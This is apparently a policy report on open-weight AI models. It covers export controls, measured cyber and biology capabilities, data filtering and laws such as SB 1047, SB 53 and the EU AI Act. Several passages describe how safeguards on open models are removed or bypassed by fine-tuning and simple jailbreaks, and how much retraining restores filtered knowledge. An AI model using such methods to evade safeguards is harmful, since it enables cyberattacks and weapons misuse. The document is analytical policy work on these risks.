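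If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the letter would have come too late. The power to require a licence because of military intelligence risks would not have applied either, because it covers only items subject to the regulations, and the regulations exclude published weights.

It is harder to say whether a letter sent on June 8, before such a release, could have prevented it. The weights would still have been unpublished and so could have been controlled, and the 2018 Act does not limit interim controls to closed models. But the developer could argue that posting the weights would lawfully take them out of the regulations, and no court has settled this. For anyone who wants export law to prevent an open release, this question matters more than the dispute over hosted access.

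Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the directive, and advertised it as a model that customers anywhere could run on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call this release, and others that followed from Brazil and Japan, a response to the American action. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai must have built the model well before the directive. They are more convincing in their broader argument that a government that cuts off a hosted model overnight gives foreign customers a reason to prefer weights they can keep. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI that such a cutoff would hurt American AI companies too.

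### Where controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One is the first upload of the weights, though controlling it would require the regulatory changes described above. Others are what a developer needs to build a strong open model and what a user needs to run one.

Limiting access to closed models may slow a foreign developer that relies on distillation to build an open model. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that the June directive arose partly from fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5 and might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised this issue with it. A measure aimed at that danger could target suspicious accounts and heavy automated use without barring every foreigner.

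Chips are a more established target of export controls than weights. Training a leading model takes large clusters of chips, and so does serving the biggest open models to many users. The Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) gives this as a reason controls on AI might last longer than the encryption controls of the 1990s, which failed after strong encryption software became freely available worldwide. A laptop could run that software, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs a rack of expensive processors to run it. This advantage of chip controls shrinks as smaller models improve, because many of them can run on a consumer graphics card.

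Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that even chip controls work, since the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. They suggest that the controls may have hastened this by pushing China to build a cheaper and more open industry. The gap did narrow, but that does not show how large it would have been without the controls. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and rivals to develop substitutes, as happened with night vision equipment and communications satellites. He also warns that loose controls let technology leak, which matters more now that the United States has a capable competitor.

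Chip controls also apply whether or not a developer plans to publish its weights. They make every large model in the restricted country slower and more expensive to build, including closed and harmless ones. They delay open release for an unknown length of time, until a developer somewhere trains a strong enough model and uploads it.

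## What tests of open-weight models have found

If export controls only delay strong open models, the case for a prohibition depends on how far those models trail closed ones and what people can do with them. Researchers have measured both since 2025, but much more thoroughly for cyberattacks than for biology.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The study gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest required more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before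 it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models did worse at long attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. Overall, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

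AISI is less confident in the network results because they come from only a few simulations and because a model may stall from a general difficulty with long tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI could not tell from its July results how soon an open model would match them.

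Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. On this index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. The lag of any single model is less certain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released eight months earlier) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released five months earlier), but the margins of error are several points wide.

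The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those with private questions, probably because public questions end up in training data and make some models look better than they are. This may also explain why CAISI put V4-Pro further behind than DeepSeek did. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, V4-Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's report. CAISI also found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

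Two more estimates cover only hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and timed ten security professionals for comparison, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

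| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
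| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. Lyptus measured how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model fails at it half the time. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months for the best models. If open models trail by L months and the length doubles every D months, they can manage tasks

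2^(−L/D)

times as long as the best closed models can. Lyptus found the same value for L and D, so the ratio is one half. The best closed models in its study handled tasks of about three hours, which implies about an hour and a half for open ones. As long as the doubling continues, a constant lag means a growing difference in hours.

The lag may be increasing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a forecast that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American developers had made distillation harder. The article also reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

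### What open models can do in cyberattacks

The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

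K3 came closer on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone had directed it to and given it a way in.

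K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, but someone with a private copy can keep trying. If its true success rate were 10 percent and its attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With only ten runs to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Real networks also have defenders who may notice the first failure, whereas the simulation had none and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

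AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although more runs don't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

These comparisons measure ability with as little interference from safeguards as possible. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' filters for their tests, but the public versions have them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The practical difference for a criminal is therefore smaller than the difference in scores, and a weaker model that always complies may be more useful to them than a stronger one that refuses and gets them reported.

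By September an open model had come much closer to the ability that K3 lacked. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

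*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime anyone can study it to find the flaw. If a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could copy files from their computer.

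Large-scale harm from open models is harder to show. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence of interest, but not much evidence of harm. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the predicted disaster had not happened, even though GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. He added that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April.

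A wave of critical software flaws that people named "Black October" then followed, and reports of hacking increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the argument but conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. With the Firefox flaw, for instance, the attacker still has to get victims to visit the website.

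The events of October do not settle the dispute. A count of newly disclosed flaws does not show whether people found them with open or closed models, or whether the finders were attackers or defenders. The fact that no collapse occurred within two months is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". It is much weaker evidence about slower damage, since criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often discover a break-in months later.

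The tests show that anyone can download a model with serious cyberattack skills, and that open models gain these skills about half a year after closed ones, which leaves governments little time to act. The tests do not show how much additional damage open release has done.

### What open models add in biology

The evidence on biology is thinner, partly because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a real weapon. The most direct study of an open model is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking.

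Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biology and for hacking. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what they could do. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

The reassuring result applied only to gpt-oss-120b, however, and later open models soon passed o3, the model used for comparison. On the Epoch AI index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3, while Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 eight months later. That is slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI, as a precaution, treated as having reached the High threshold in biology. The index measures general ability, so this doesn't prove that K2.6 is dangerous in biology, but OpenAI's result provides no reassurance about the open models of 2026.

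A model that knows a great deal about viruses may still not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The trial found no benefit from the models, but so few people completed the sequence that it had little chance of detecting a moderate one.

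The results for individual tasks leave more room for concern. The group with models did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models either slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

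Models gave much more help with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models answered questions relevant to biosecurity about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert results.

The two studies suggest that in 2025, models could supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacks, but practical skill remained an obstacle, one NTIA had expected in 2024. Both studies used leading models of 2025, not specifically open ones, but open models have since caught up with those in general ability. Neither study covers the stronger models of late 2026.

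As support for a prohibition, these results are evidence of a possible danger more than a demonstrated one. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, which would matter a great deal if the result could be an epidemic. Ruling that out would require many more participants, and since each one takes weeks, better models would probably appear before the trial finished.

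### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusals are easy to undo because the dangerous information is still in the model. A developer could avoid this problem by training the model without that information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

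The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through further training. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and far longer than any other published defence for open weights.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about a two-thousandth of the 550 billion on which the models were first trained. Training on that many tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, by the rule of thumb for training compute. A single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed could do this in less than nine hours. A group with a few chips would have enough computing power, and its main difficulty would be assembling enough suitable text. The defence therefore works best against people with little expertise,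 who are also the people a dangerous model would help most.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using relevant documents that the researchers gave them, as a user or search tool might. A filtered model can thus still explain and connect published material, although it cannot fill the gaps from memory.

Another approach confines the dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, describe one such method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, examples from the dangerous subject change only the weights reserved for it, which the developer later deletes. In principle, a company could offer the full model to vetted biologists and publish the version without those weights.

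The researchers tried this by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. But the knowledge did eventually return, and the model had only 254 million weights, about one eleven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The experiment could not show whether the separation would hold in a model as large as Kimi K3.

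Moonshot AI has since applied filtering to a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the training data but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it was still better at hacking than K3.

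The results probably differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts and procedures, which a developer can leave out without harming the rest of the model. Hacking draws on the ability to read code and work patiently through a problem, which customers also want from a programming assistant. Filtering is a plausible alternative to a ban for biology, provided that testers attack the model before its release. For hacking, it has so far produced a modest reduction in ability, which general progress can cancel within one generation of models.

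### Attackers and defenders

Opponents of a ban answer that defenders need capable open models as much as attackers do. Their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after safeguards on hosted models blocked their requests.

The safeguards failed there because the text of an attack looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repeat the attack or understand it. A provider that tightens its filters to stop criminals will also block more defenders, often during an emergency. The incident also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent attacks, since investigators traced the intruding agents to OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed.

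Defenders do not necessarily need the weights of the strongest models to be public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work. With such access before the attack, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had anything comparable.

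However, providers choose whom to trust with this kind of access, and they may leave out the maintainer of a small but widely used program. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot, when announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro, argued that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence. Their argument is strongest when open models are somewhat behind the frontier, as they have been, because defenders with early access can repair the most important software before everyone else, including attackers, gets similar tools some months later.

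Whether that sequence favours defenders depends on how quickly they can act on what they find. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days, and a model can help with nearly every step. But the fix protects only those who install it, and as the Firefox experiment showed, attackers can learn from a published fix where to look. Hospitals, factories and public agencies that update their systems once or twice a year would be worse off under open release even if the software industry as a whole benefited.

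Amodei's argument that biology favours the attacker rests on the same comparison of speeds, and the defender is worse off in biology. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, so vaccines do not always take years, as Amodei suggests they do. But Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of that publication. While the virus spread, nearly all the remaining time went into trials, manufacturing and distribution, where a language model can help much less.

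## California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: conditions on release instead of a ban

A legislature may prefer to allow open releases with conditions, because their danger differs so much between models and between subjects. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the European Union did it in its AI Act. Neither measure forbids developers to publish weights, but critics called both de facto bans on open models, because some conditions that a company can meet for a model on its own servers are impossible to meet for copies on other people's computers.

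### What SB 1047 asked of developers

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February, and the legislature passed the final version in late August. The bill would have applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold was fixed in the statute, apart from adjustments for inflation.

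The central rule barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity.

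The definition contained a version of the marginal risk test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. A company therefore could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous large model, as Meta's first framework might have allowed, but it could have pointed to a model too small for the bill to cover.

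Before training a model, developers would also have had to protect it against theft, publish a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

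The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that had just crossed the cost threshold, the first penalty could not have exceeded about $10 million, although the state could also have sought damages. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation, but for open weights a court order would have helped only before the upload. Developers would have had until 30 days after release to submit the statement containing their risk assessment, so unless an employee or someone else warned the state earlier, it might have learned of the danger only after the weights were public.

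### Answering for what strangers do

Opponents of SB 1047 focused on derivative models, which other people make by modifying a released model. To publish weights lawfully, a developer would have had to assess the risk from changes made by people it did not know and could not supervise. Opponents argued that no developer could do this reliably, so a cautious company would not publish any covered model, whether dangerous or not. The shutdown requirement looked even worse in early debate, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

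The final text addressed the second complaint by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training and operation of models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. A company that had published its weights would therefore not have broken the law by failing to stop other people's copies. The duty to protect derivatives against misuse was also limited to those the developer controlled. A separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down their customers' models, which might have included some copies of published models, but not those on smaller machines.

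Wiener's August amendments also softened the standard of care for developers, from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care". Bustamante, in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the same amendments followed advice from industry and removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. A nine-member board remained, with one seat for the open-source community.

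Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties. Hobbyists and small firms would have stayed far below those thresholds. The original developer would have remained responsible for the models they fine-tuned if the risk had been unreasonable when it published the weights.

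After the amendments, the bar on release still covered copies outside the developer's control. Testers had to consider what others could do by retraining the model or removing its safeguards. The bill also voided contract terms, including those in licences, that shifted the developer's liability to others.

SB 1047's definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with compute below the limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, and a court might still have found that the original model had "materially enabled" any resulting harm.

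Critics who called SB 1047 a de facto ban on open release were therefore right about some models. If retraining could remove a dangerous model's safeguards, the bill would very likely have limited the model to a hosted service, as would a strict reading of the Seoul commitments, and this was the intent. For a model that stayed harmless even after determined retraining, the bill required tests and paperwork, but developers did not have to predict what each user would do. OpenAI later ran tests of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that they were feasible, at least for a large company.

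The more persuasive complaint was that the bill's standard was unclear. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical definition, and a court might have decided what it meant only after a disaster. Courts would have had to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of firms with similarly powerful models. This would have helped a careful developer, but the developer still could not have known in advance whether publishing a model's weights was safe from a lawsuit. After publishing them, a company could not tighten the model's safeguards as the standard became clearer, as it could with a hosted model.

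### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. His stated reasons did not include protecting open models, which the message does not mention.

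The first objection suggests covering more models, but the second suggests requiring less of some. Both concern the bill's coverage more than its prohibition on release, which did depend on risk. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

But Newsom was right that the thresholds missed important models. ESM3, the biology model, used a hundredth of the compute needed to meet the threshold, and Kimi K3 probably used about a fifth. The state agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute threshold alone, because the $100 million cost threshold would have remained. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, $100 million pays for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times the estimate for K3. The bill would probably not have covered any open model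 released by late 2026, although critics called it a ban on open models.

### What California and New York kept

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, also by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not bar release or require developers to be able to shut models down. It keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

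SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying". But it requires little that would hinder an open release. A framework must describe cybersecurity practices only for "unreleased" weights, so publishing them is not a security failure. The law requires no delay between the risk report and the release of the weights, so outsiders may first read about a danger when it is too late to withdraw the model.

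SB 53 retains a limited form of the bar. If a large developer releases a dangerous model that its own framework says not to release, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives some legal force to promises like those made at Seoul, but the company still writes the promise and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law would still have allowed Meta to replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", as it did in April 2026. SB 53 also imposes no general duty to prevent harm from derivative models.

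New York's legislature at first went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon or crimes a model commits autonomously. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

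That version dealt more carefully with harm caused by other people. A developer would be responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards from open weights, but it could have argued that a particular attack was possible but not probable. It would have had a harder time denying that withholding the weights was a way to prevent the attack, if a court accepted that as a safety measure.

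To close the distillation loophole, the original RAISE Act also covered any smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the compute used to train the smaller model cost more than $5 million. No other American law discussed here has a comparable rule.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier article and follows SB 53 closely. It drops the bar on risky deployment and the rules on distillation and on harm by other people.

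The final text forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contact persons, not the model's safety. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that Hochul signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. So neither state ended up with a legal test of whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

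### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union passed the AI Act in June 2024. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the recital in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this test.

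A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold or classify a smaller model, such as ESM3, as posing systemic risk.

Developers of open models below the threshold do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information package for companies that build on the model. To qualify under Article 53 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it freely, and its weights must be public along with information on its architecture and use. Llama 2's licence shut out the largest companies, so it would be hard to fit within those conditions. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

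A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, but the duties this restores are mainly paperwork. The heavier duties come from Article 55, which applies to open and closed models alike. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the main requirements. Developers must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

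The duty to mitigate risks from "use" raises the same question as SB 1047 about copies that the developer does not control. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. It leaves that to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

The Code, published in July 2025, does not prohibit open release. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model. One suggested measure is staged access, which can include withholding the weights at first. The security requirements end once a developer publishes the weights, and they do not apply to models less capable than one already available for download.

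This makes the Code similar to the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator can question the company's judgement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral, which publishes weights, signed the Code and Meta did not. A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the duties. It must show the Commission other adequate ways of complying, under a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

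The EU AI Act treats derivative models similarly to SB 1047. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's responsibilities for the modification if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The original developer must consider foreseeable modifications when assessing risks, but the Act does not make it the provider of every version that others produce.

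### What a recall can achieve

The Act also gives the Commission a power that none of the American laws above contain. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a provider that does not comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. The Commission may talk to the provider first, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

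Publishing a model free of charge does not exempt it from this power. The Act's definition of making a model available on the market, included in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers free supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers would almost certainly qualify, though a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned copy for fun might not.

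The term "recall" fits a file awkwardly. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aiming to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act doesn't define either term separately for models, but the word "aiming" suggests that a measure can qualify as a recall without retrieving every copy.

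After an open release, the provider could take down its own files and hosted service, ask other sites to remove their copies, and warn users, but private copies would keep working. Article 93 is addressed to the provider, so the Commission also could not use it against everyone who had downloaded the weights and passed them on.

The power to restrict a model is more useful before the developer uploads its weights. The Commission should already know about a large model from the developer's notification, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers do not need its permission to release a model and do not have to wait for an evaluation to finish. To stop a dangerous open release, the Commission would have to recognise the danger and act while the developer still had the only copy.

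Early experience with the EU AI Act is not very encouraging. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai.

All these powers are in force in December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to investigate, order measures and impose fines since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that summer postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments left the power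 to restrict or recall models in place.

The Commission began with a milder tool, sending its first formal requests for information on August 29. Some concerned model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For open models, the request about monitoring may be the hardest to answer.

### A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP

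Suppose a developer has trained a language model from scratch with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and wants to publish its weights.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| ICFG proposal | Never adopted | Forbidden |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | No duties |
| SB 53 | In force | No duties |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced | No duties |
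| RAISE Act, final version | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No duties |
| EU AI Act | In force | Allowed after testing and mitigation |

The American laws would not apply because the model used only two-fifths of their compute threshold, but they could if the developer had not started from scratch. SB 1047 would have covered the model if the developer had used the 4 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune an existing covered model, since that exceeds the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 and would have cost well over $10 million. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so if the developer had used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to build an earlier version, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer would have to publish a report. The 2025 RAISE Act could have covered the model if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

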